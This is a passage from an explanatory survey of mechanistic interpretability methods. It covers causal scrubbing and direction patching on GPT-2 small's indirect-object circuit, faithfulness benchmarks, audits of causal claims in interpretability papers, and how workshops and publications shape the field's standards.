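The work on this circuit inspired *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which came from the same AI safety organisation, Redwood Research. A hypothesis about how a model works implies that many changes to the model's activations should not affect its behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all those changes at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

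On the names task, a researcher would first draw the hypothesis as a diagram showing which components depend on which others and what each represents. The researcher would then work backwards from the output, replacing each component's inputs. If an input is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement comes from a randomly chosen sentence. Otherwise, it comes from a sentence that matches the original in whatever the input is supposed to represent.

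Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their output for the sentence about Mary and John with their output for "When Susan and Peter went to the park, Peter gave a book to" should then not lower the score, because the repeated name is second in both. If the heads also carry the name itself, the replacement will lower the score.

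Redwood's researchers prefer random replacements to averages because an average may be a value that the head never produces. If a head outputs 1 on half the sentences and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, and later layers may respond to 0 in an unusual way. A random replacement is always a value that the head does produce, so it removes only the connection between the head's output and the current sentence.

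Alexandre Variengien, one of the discoverers of the circuit, later tested it by giving its paths the original sentence and all other paths a sentence from the same template with different names. This tests whether the circuit has the right connections, but not the claims about what each connection carries. The average logit difference was 1.854, about 50% of the original. It fell to 22% of the original when he also specified how the circuit's heads could use the MLP layers.

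The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.127 in the first test. If they were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about a fifth of the time, whereas the intact model does so 0.7% of the time.

Variengien gave two reasons why this score was much lower than 87%. Random replacements do more damage here than averages. Scrubbing also selects individual paths, whereas the earlier test selected whole heads, which could still pass information along paths that were not in the diagram. He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but he concluded that many more paths mattered, that there was no good way to describe them briefly, and that the explanation was "not as good as I thought".

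Simpler explanations also did poorly under scrubbing. In a two-layer model, the basic account of an induction head, like the one for "red green blue", preserved only 35% of the performance. When Redwood Research revised the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other connections, the figure rose to 86%.

A false hypothesis can still pass the test. If it leaves out components that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, the remaining components may seem to account for all of it. The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. Redwood Research suggested letting a critic add details to a hypothesis to see whether any of them changes the score.

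The percentage of loss recovered is also hard to interpret. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, the model's loss is 2.1 and the scrubbed model's loss is 2.6. The explanation has recovered 7.4 of the 7.9 difference, or 94%. But a loss of 2.6 might be typical of a model a hundred times smaller, so the explanation could be missing everything that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, wrote a few months later that he was "pretty confused" about what such numbers meant.

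Shlegeris later went further, writing that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy and that he did not expect anyone to. He said the results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability, and he recommended judging methods by their success at practical tasks instead. One circuit at 50% and a few small models are thin evidence for such a general claim. But he also noted that the method makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little incentive to use it and plausibly explains why few did.

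### Patching a direction

Wang's team patched whole heads. Features are often directions in activation space, so other researchers tried patching just one direction and leaving the rest of an activation unchanged. If $\mathbf v$ is a direction of length one, patching from sentence A into sentence B gives

$$\mathbf a_B^{\text{patched}}=\mathbf a_B+(p_A-p_B)\,\mathbf v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the two activations lie along $\mathbf v$. If the output changes as though the feature had changed, it is tempting to conclude that $\mathbf v$ is where the model represents the feature.

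Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can be wrong. Their argument needs only two dimensions. Suppose the first number in an activation differs between sentences A and B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number would change the output if it changed, but it is 0 for both sentences. The first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant. Let

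$$\mathbf a_A=(1,0),\qquad \mathbf a_B=(-1,0),\qquad \mathbf v=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$$

Then $p_A=1/\sqrt2$ and $p_B=-1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,\mathbf v=(1,1)$ to $\mathbf a_B$ and gives $(0,1)$. The output changes because the second number is now 1, although it is normally 0 for both sentences. The diagonal direction correlates with the feature because of the first number and affects the output because of the second. Patching the whole activation would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged, which is correct because this part of the model plays no role.

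MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 internal activations and reduces them to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the activations have no effect on the outputs. Some of these directions may still correlate with the feature.

In the names task, Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names. This result matters because the search selects for any direction whose patch changes the output in the desired way, including one that activates a dormant pathway.

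They also applied the search to the running list of activations that every layer adds to, and found a direction for the same position information. Further experiments on the mechanism supported its role. They could check this because Wang's team had already worked out where the information should be, which researchers wouldn't know in a model without a known circuit.

In January 2024 Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions.

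The disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of an activation. A defender could describe the dormant case as two real representations of the feature that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one. Makelov and colleagues found this reading implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. On either reading, a successful patch shows that changing a direction can steer the model, but a researcher needs other evidence that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

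### Attempts at a common yardstick

In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers measure them. A researcher has to decide whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, and whether to replace their values with zeros, averages or values from another sentence. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. For the indirect-object circuit, switching from ablating whole heads with averages to ablating connections with values from other sentences lowered the score from 87% to about 50%, even though the heads and the task stayed the same.

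Claudia Shi and colleagues tried to replace such percentages with statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. The team applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had written into a transformer by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. One circuit, which completes the descriptions in Python code, passed the minimality test. In two of the others, the team could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

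The hand-written circuits passed, which is a useful positive control because it shows that a circuit can meet the criteria. A failure is harder to interpret, since a strict test can reject a circuit that is nearly right. Shi's team used the ideal as a standard for measuring and improving circuits.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), compares methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are indirect object identification and arithmetic, which researchers had studied extensively, and two less-studied sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the results for scoring on a private test set, so they cannot tune a method to the test.

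One part of the benchmark scores circuits of many sizes, so that a team isn't rewarded for choosing the size at which its method looks best. It separately scores how much performance a circuit recovers and how closely the circuit matches the model. Leaving the negative name movers out of the indirect-object circuit can raise the logit difference, which improves the first score but may worsen the second.

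In the benchmark's first results, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to switch off. Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search did best on this part, and sparse autoencoder units did no better than ordinary neurons. Later in 2025, teams in a competition based on the benchmark improved on the original circuit results, partly by combining several methods.

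The success of distributed alignment search does not refute Makelov and colleagues, because the benchmark measures the effects of interventions, and they objected to inferring from those effects what the model normally does. More generally, a common test makes scores comparable but doesn't establish what they mean. Researchers can now compare two methods under the same ablation, but they still have to justify the choice of ablation.

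The indirect-object circuit is also becoming less useful as a test because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by the language model GPT-5, which lists the main types of attention head and identifies individual heads by number. GPT-5 wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic and describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the score of "John", when they mainly redirect the name movers' attention. The description is still accurate enough that an AI agent could appear to discover the circuit while partly recalling it from training.

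### When both names appear twice

An explanation should also predict something new. If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang's team added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the first mention of the two names and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer passage did not cause the increase. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

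The same experiment is evidence against the three-step procedure. When both names are repeated, the procedure removes both and leaves no answer, yet the model still ranks the right name above the other about 77% of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong raises this difficulty and the question of what the paper's explanation predicts in such cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied such variations and reported that the model reuses all the heads in the circuit, with some additional connections between them, even on prompts where the procedure should fail. The heads are therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour than the short description of what they do together, which was the part a person could easily remember and apply.

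The evidence is strongest for the name movers, where path patching, attention patterns and a direct calculation of what the heads copy all agree. Several interventions, and a formula that fits the results with an average error of 7%, support the claim that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, mostly by position. The team did not explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend, and described its checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads as incomplete.

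The claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism has mixed support. The circuit passed when the team removed random sets or whole types of head, but the worst-case search and causal scrubbing both indicate that important parts are missing. The naive version also scores well, with a smaller faithfulness gap than the 26-head circuit. The explanation may not extend far beyond GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that act directly on the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

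## Causal claims in interpretability papers and what their evidence supports

The experiments on GPT-2 small support some claims about the indirect-object circuit much better than others, but readers cannot tell which from the phrase "the circuit" alone. In 2026, two teams audited interpretability papers, and both concluded that the papers commonly claim more about causes than their methods can establish. The audits have weaknesses, and some of the best grounds for concern come from experiments on networks.

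### Identification assumptions

Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who did not. The difference measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would otherwise have earned about the same. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the data to support one causal conclusion over others. If the most ambitious workers chose the course, the assumption fails, and a larger sample will not help. Econometricians expect a paper to state its identification assumptions early. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same.

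Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a gender, and it writes "el doctor". Researchers want to know whether it chose the masculine because of the profession. In a hypothetical dataset, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and the researchers find a neuron that controls whether the model writes "el". They can validate this finding thoroughly by showing that the neuron is active in every sentence about a doctor and that switching it off removes the "el". But the neuron may detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. To tell these apart, the researchers need data in which profession and gender vary separately, such as sentences about male nurses.

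### Ten papers, then thirty

Lin and Liu first chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. One coder assessed each paper on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the abstract make a causal claim, and on what basis? | 8 imply one, 2 make one outright, none names a basis for it |
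| B | Does the main text state identification assumptions? | None has a dedicated section, 6 discuss some, 4 state none |
| C | Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None does so fully, 3 do so in part, 7 do not |
| D | Does it present a validation score as if that established the cause? | 5 do, 3 do in part, 2 do not |

The two papers that distinguished validation from identification, one on the subspace illusion and the other on probes, were both critiques of existing methods.

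Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately rather than at random, so, as they acknowledge, their counts cannot show how common these habits are in the field. Some of their coding is also open to dispute. They write that the team in the indirect-object paper patched ten attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They also record no test in that paper that could have counted against its claim, but the team ran a worst-case search for missing parts, which tested the assumption that the circuit covers every relevant pathway, and the circuit failed.

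Two coders then independently labelled thirty papers. Lin and Liu measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On dimension B, the coders agreed on 57% of the papers, but $\kappa$ was only 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42%. On the other three dimensions it was between 0.43 and 0.56. On dimension D, the number of papers that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

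On dimension B, the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partly stating an assumption. Lin and Liu argue that this ambiguity strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But their case would also have been stronger if the coders had agreed that the papers stated no assumptions, so it is hard to see what result could have weakened it.

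A more serious problem is that the coders of the thirty papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Lin and Liu nevertheless report that none of the thirty has a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Abstracts don't show what sections a paper has, so the evidence for this finding comes only from the first ten papers, whose main texts the coder did search.

Lin and Liu ask authors who use causal language to do five things:

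- state in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association
- name the strategy that identifies the cause
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
- discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

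For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that patching does not activate pathways the model does not normally use and that the logit difference measures the behaviour in question.

### Pearl's ladder

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of interpretability claims with the strength of their evidence. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

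Association is the weakest evidence for a causal claim. For example, a probe might predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request. This shows that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that they cause it, because something encoded in an earlier layer could affect both.

The middle rung is intervention. Researchers replace a layer's activations $h$ with other values $\tilde h$ and compare how often the model then refuses, $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$, with how often it refuses normally, $p(y)$. The $do$ marks a value that the experimenter set rather than one that occurred on its own. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is the model's only mechanism for refusing or that the change would work against a new kind of attack.

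Counterfactuals, on the top rung, concern what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful prompt would have refused if a certain activation had been different. Some of these questions are easier to answer for networks than for people, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, while a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on this rung. These remain difficult because, to show that a component is the mechanism for a behaviour, a researcher has to rule out all the others that could produce it.

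The team took 186 claims from 50 papers and, for the 185 it could score, compared the rung the method could reach with the rung the wording implied. "Correlates with" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the top rung. Of the 185 claims, 86 had no gap, 76 were worded one rung too high and 23 were worded two rungs too high. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could therefore suggest more than the method supported. Typically, a paper described an activation-patching result as the mechanism. The rate was no higher in abstracts than elsewhere, so a shortage of space does not explain it.

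Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and scored them under human supervision. The team checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% of those needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims again from the same written instructions. The share of claims they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's figure this time was 42%. The seven models' agreement on the wording of claims was below the level the team had set in advance. Even good agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from much the same literature and may have learned the same habits from it.

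The result also depends on how one reads a few common words and phrases. Twelve of the 99 claims with a gap had one only because of a phrase such as "the circuit" or a conventional verb, and without them the rate falls to 47%. The scoring conflicts with the paper's checklist for authors, which treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so an author could follow the checklist and still get a score two rungs too high. The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

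Joshi and colleagues say that the rate does not show that the findings are unreliable. One paper in the sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which went beyond what its methods could show, but several groups had independently replicated its results.

### Two readings of one small network

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may be one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

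An even smaller invented network, with two hidden units, illustrates the problem. The first unit adds the inputs, and the second adds them and subtracts 1, with negative results set to zero. The output is the first unit minus twice the second.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher treats any positive value of the first unit as "true", so the first unit computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is true when the first is true and the second is not. Another researcher treats only the value 1 as "true" for the first unit, so that unit already computes XOR and the last step passes on the answer. Both readings fit all four inputs, but they differ on where the network computes XOR.

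An intervention can distinguish the two readings. If the second unit is set to 1 while the inputs are 0 and 1, the output drops to −1, which is no longer "true". Only the first reading predicts this. In the real network, however, interventions did not show which reading was right. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. When the team started from circuits instead, it found many that computed XOR without error, and several valid readings of each.

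Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different places. That may overstate the conflict, since a network can contain two working copies of the same algorithm. Explanations that propose different algorithms are harder to reconcile. Méloux and colleagues also accept that some uses do not require a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but incompatible explanations are a problem for someone who wants to know how the network works.

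### Circuits from resampled data

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and check whether it returns the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients in this way. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

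They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. In one test, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and ran the circuit search on each. The average index was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for freshly generated examples and 0.799 for reworded prompts. The last figure is not quite comparable because the team did not reword the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

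Changes to the method mattered more. On the task with years, the team changed how the search combined scores across examples and what it used as replacement values, and the overlap with the reference circuit fell to 0.086. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, and they shared only three. The difference in size limited the index to at most 0.36, but three shared connections out of a possible ten is still very little. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 20% and 19% of examples. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, a single shared connection. That result is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of examples, so neither was a good explanation of it.

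Part of the variation is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, it varied from one input to another by about half its average size. The gradient estimates often varied by more than their average. The team does not treat instability as proof that many circuits are equally right, because a larger dataset or a better estimate might reduce it. They recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which none of their own three averages reaches.

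### Erasing a property from activations

Researchers can also use a probe to intervene. If a probe finds grammatical number (singular or plural) in a model's activations, they can try to erase it and see whether the model starts to make mistakes with verbs. In 2024 Marc Canby and colleagues formalised two requirements for such causal probing, which Lin and Liu describe as competing. Completeness means that the intervention fully changes the target property, and selectivity that it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity of a control task, which compares two accuracies.)

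Erasing one property completely can conflict with leaving others intact when the properties overlap. Suppose grammatical number lies along the direction $(1,0)$ and tense along $(0.6,0.8)$. Erasing everything along the number direction reduces the tense direction to $(0,0.8)$, shortening it from 1 to 0.8. Erasing only half shortens it to about 0.85 but leaves half of the number component.

Trying to remove information about grammatical number from a model can give misleading results if some of that information remains or if the removal also damages information about tense. If the model still gets its verbs right, it may be using what remains of number. If it starts making mistakes, the damage to tense may be responsible.

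### Four remedies

The proposed remedies differ in how they would treat the two circuits for the task with years, which performed alike but shared only three connections. Lin and Liu would ask the researcher to state the assumption that no other circuit performs the task, and to say what would count against it. Joshi and colleagues would ask the researcher to write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", or find evidence for the stronger claim. Under their checklist, the researcher would also state which alternatives the experiment did not rule out and where the result stops applying.

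Lee and colleagues set three conditions for an interpretability claim. It must be possible to refute the claim with a test, the claim must hold across runs and on somewhat different data, and it must predict something about the model that nobody has yet observed. The claim about the circuit that handles years would probably fail the second condition. In the translation example, the two interpretations of the neuron lead to different predictions about men who are not doctors, so researchers can decide between them by testing a prediction.

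Lee and colleagues also graded four families of methods, and none met all three conditions. Visualisations of attention met none. Probes did best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, since their features can depend on the data used to train them. In one study, a feature for refusal found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper gives no scoring rules for the grades, so they are best read as informed opinion.

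Barez and colleagues want a set of measurements. They propose five dimensions for evaluating any method:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the measured effect of intervening on it
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- stability: whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and wording
- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
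- human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

The overlap between the two circuits would count against them on stability. The framework is the most thorough of the four, and the only one that requires tests on people. But most of its scores are validation metrics, so Lin and Liu's slogan applies to them too. The necessity score, for example, is

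$$\text{necessity}(S)=1-\frac{\text{average performance with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{average performance of the intact model}}$$

The three name movers in GPT-2 small score only 0.05 because backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. A researcher who knew only the score would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. To interpret the score correctly, the researcher also needs to know whether the model has backup heads, which is the kind of assumption Lin and Liu want papers to state.

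### What exploratory work can be asked to do

One objection is that useful exploratory work cannot meet all these demands. Researchers often do not know which assumptions matter until they have run the experiment. The indirect-object team learned about the backup heads by removing the name movers, and could not have listed them in advance. If reviewers had required five dimensions of evidence and a study with human subjects, the team might never have published the circuit that later researchers tested and corrected. Barez and colleagues concede that the full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies and that its pass marks may be arbitrary. Lin and Liu also mention the risk that authors will copy a standard list of assumptions into every paper without thinking about them.

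This reply works better against some of the demands than others. Writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" and saying that nobody has looked for alternatives take no extra work. Rerunning a search on resampled data takes only computing time, at least with the fast gradient methods. A list of assumptions can include untested ones, and Lin and Liu would accept a statement of what finding would count against each. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration or make publication harder. They prefer a narrow claim with clear limits to a broad one that sounds better supported than it is.

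The evidence a claim needs also depends on how the claim will be used. Joshi and colleagues point out that a classifier that only has to separate two groups of prompts can work without identifying individual features, whereas editing a single fact requires identifying the right ones. They accept that a method that merely works may be enough for exploration, but they object to relying on it in safety-critical systems, because edits to a model's knowledge have stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes have failed on data unlike their training set.

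## How interpretability's workshops and publications set its standards

A checklist for causal claims has little effect unless someone holds researchers to it. In most sciences, journal editors and reviewers do this, but interpretability researchers have published some of their most influential work in an online journal, on a company's website, on forums and at workshops. The people who run these venues decide what kind of evidence gets attention, and their preferences have differed.

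### Distill and the Circuits essays

Distill was an online machine learning journal that published from 2017 to 2021 and favoured clear, interactive explanation. Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent, is a typical example. According to an editorial (Distill, 2018), each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and reviewers raised objections in the repository's issue tracker, as programmers do with bugs. Readers could see more of the review process than at an ordinary journal. The editors also encouraged "active reproducibility", which meant making results convenient to reproduce, not merely possible. For example, an author could put the analysis in a notebook that ran in the reader's browser.

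In March 2020 Distill began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of invited short articles and critical commentary on the inner workings of image networks. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), compared this work to biologists' early use of the microscope. It claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

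*Zoom In* also discussed how to judge interpretability research, since the field had no shared way to do so. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark that scored each method, while those who studied how people use computers wanted tests with users. *Zoom In* proposed a third approach, modeled on natural science, in which researchers investigate a network much as they would an organism. On this view, a careful description of what a neuron responds to counts as a result, as a drawing of a cell did for an early microscopist.

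The organisers of the 2019 workshop on deep learning phenomena had also taken natural science as their model, but they wanted measurements and replications. The Circuits articles were more exploratory and were presented as early-stage work. This suited a new subject, but the third claim, about different networks, still needed much more evidence than close study of one network could supply.

The volunteer editors of the journal Distill announced a one-year hiatus in 2021 and warned that it might become indefinite. They had struggled with burnout and were no longer sure that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to self-publish.

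### Reports on a company's website

Olah and others from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic, where they started the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021. It publishes the company's long research reports without conference review. These include Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads and the 2023 report by Bricken and colleagues on sparse autoencoders.

The doubts of Distill's editors make up much of the case for this arrangement. A report on a website can be as long as the subject requires, include interactive figures and appear as soon as it is ready. Some people in the AI alignment community had another reason to avoid academic venues, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field. They feared that publishing would help others build more dangerous systems, though some of their colleagues wanted closer contact with academics.

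Unreviewed work can be careful, even though no independent reviewer can insist on another experiment. Bricken and colleagues included a random-weight control, which many reviewed papers lack, although their model had only one layer. The control later gave a much less favourable result on larger models. A conference reviewer might have asked for tests on larger models, but might equally have been satisfied without them.

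A second objection concerns Anthropic's influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the rest of the field often focuses on whatever Anthropic publishes. They list eleven follow-ups to the 2023 report from 2024 alone. Language researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, but that earlier work had not prompted a similar surge of follow-up work.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

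Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were the dominant method for image networks and were attracting criticism. The distinction was clear among researchers who worked on images, but those who worked on language already studied neurons, attention and probes, and some tested their findings with interventions. When the Circuits group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field with similar aims and an established community.

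Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people now use the term in four ways, two based on the research itself and two on who did it. The table applies all four to two imaginary studies by a language researcher outside Olah's circle.

| Use of the term | What counts as mechanistic | A probe with no intervention | An ablation that identifies a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Explanations by causes inside the network | No | Yes |
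| Broad technical | Any study of a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that grew up around the term | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Yes | Yes |

Barez and colleagues' definition is close to the narrow technical one. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, in which an explanation must trace the whole path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is only part of an explanation, because a full one would also have to show how the model detects that the text repeats.

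The cultural meanings arose because the two communities rarely met. Until the middle of 2023, researchers who called their work mechanistic mostly shared it on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers did not know this community was growing. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition of the field and said it differed from the rest of interpretability in its "culture" and "research taste". He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique. Other researchers had applied activation patching to neural networks two years before that paper.

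Language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers ignored their work. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several such posts, which are better evidence of resentment than of neglect, because nobody counted citations. They also observe that popular tutorials begin the history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, a claim that is easier to check. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the language side of the divide, though they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda.

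The communities also tested their claims differently, and each could have avoided some mistakes by learning from the other. In 2018 and 2019, some language researchers found that probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and their field began to demand better baselines. Sparse autoencoder researchers ran into a similar problem with random transformers in 2025. Mechanistic researchers were more likely than language researchers to use interventions to check what attention patterns seemed to show.

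By 2024 many language researchers had adopted the label "mechanistic" themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to practical reasons, such as grants and the interest of new students. Readers therefore can't infer much from the label about what evidence to expect in a paper.

### What the workshops ask for

BlackboxNLP first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language-processing research. In 2020 the ACL's own conference added a track for interpretability and analysis. The workshop's full papers go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and appear in permanent proceedings. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025.

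The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop began at ICML in 2024. Its organisers welcomed any work that advanced a principled understanding of model internals, including software, negative results and position papers. They also counted usefulness to other researchers as a merit. When a developer asked on LessWrong whether a paper about a tool would qualify, an organiser advised giving examples of tasks that had been hard for interpretability researchers and were now easy.

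For its second meeting, at NeurIPS 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked authors to "convincingly argue" that their work advanced the field. The organisers added in their *Reminder* (2025) that they would accept inconclusive results if authors were clear about the work's strengths and weaknesses, but would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations. They also told reviewers to consider reproducibility, and invited replications and critiques.

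Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the NeurIPS workshop drew more than 600 people. They planned the third workshop, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. It was non-archival, and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited papers that the main conference had already accepted. Acceptance there served more to get work discussed than to certify its quality. ICML 2025 hosted a separate workshop, Actionable Interpretability, for research that puts findings about networks to practical use.

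Workshops need approval from the conferences that host them. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe choosing 44 of 247 proposals, compared with about 150 proposals the year before. They made every decision without outside reviewers. They thought about 70 proposals would have made excellent workshops, and they narrowed these down partly by personal taste. Mechanistic interpretability got one of the places, so its standards were discussed publicly in Seoul, but a different pair of chairs might not have chosen it.

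Venues' publications are easier to document than their effects. The Circuits thread gave the field its name, and many researchers followed up on the 2023 autoencoder report. An attendance of 600 shows interest, but not that attendees now run more controls. The rule about limitations may have made authors more candid, but it is equally possible that those who submitted were already candid. To find out, someone would have to compare the same authors' papers from before and after the rule, or count the rejections it caused.

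### A track for reproductions

There is better evidence that research influences venues. For 2026, BlackboxNLP created a special track on reproducibility and reliability because, its organisers said, popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They invited papers of up to six pages that reproduce an established result and then test it further. They especially wanted random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on datasets and models that the original paper had not covered.

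An effect size is how large a difference is, as opposed to how certain it is that the difference exists. In the hypothetical example of a sentiment probe and twenty random copies, training had an effect of 7 points. An author who reproduced such a result could repeat the comparison on two other models. If the effect were 8 points in one and zero in the other, readers would know more about the claim than they could learn from the original paper, even though the author had invented nothing.

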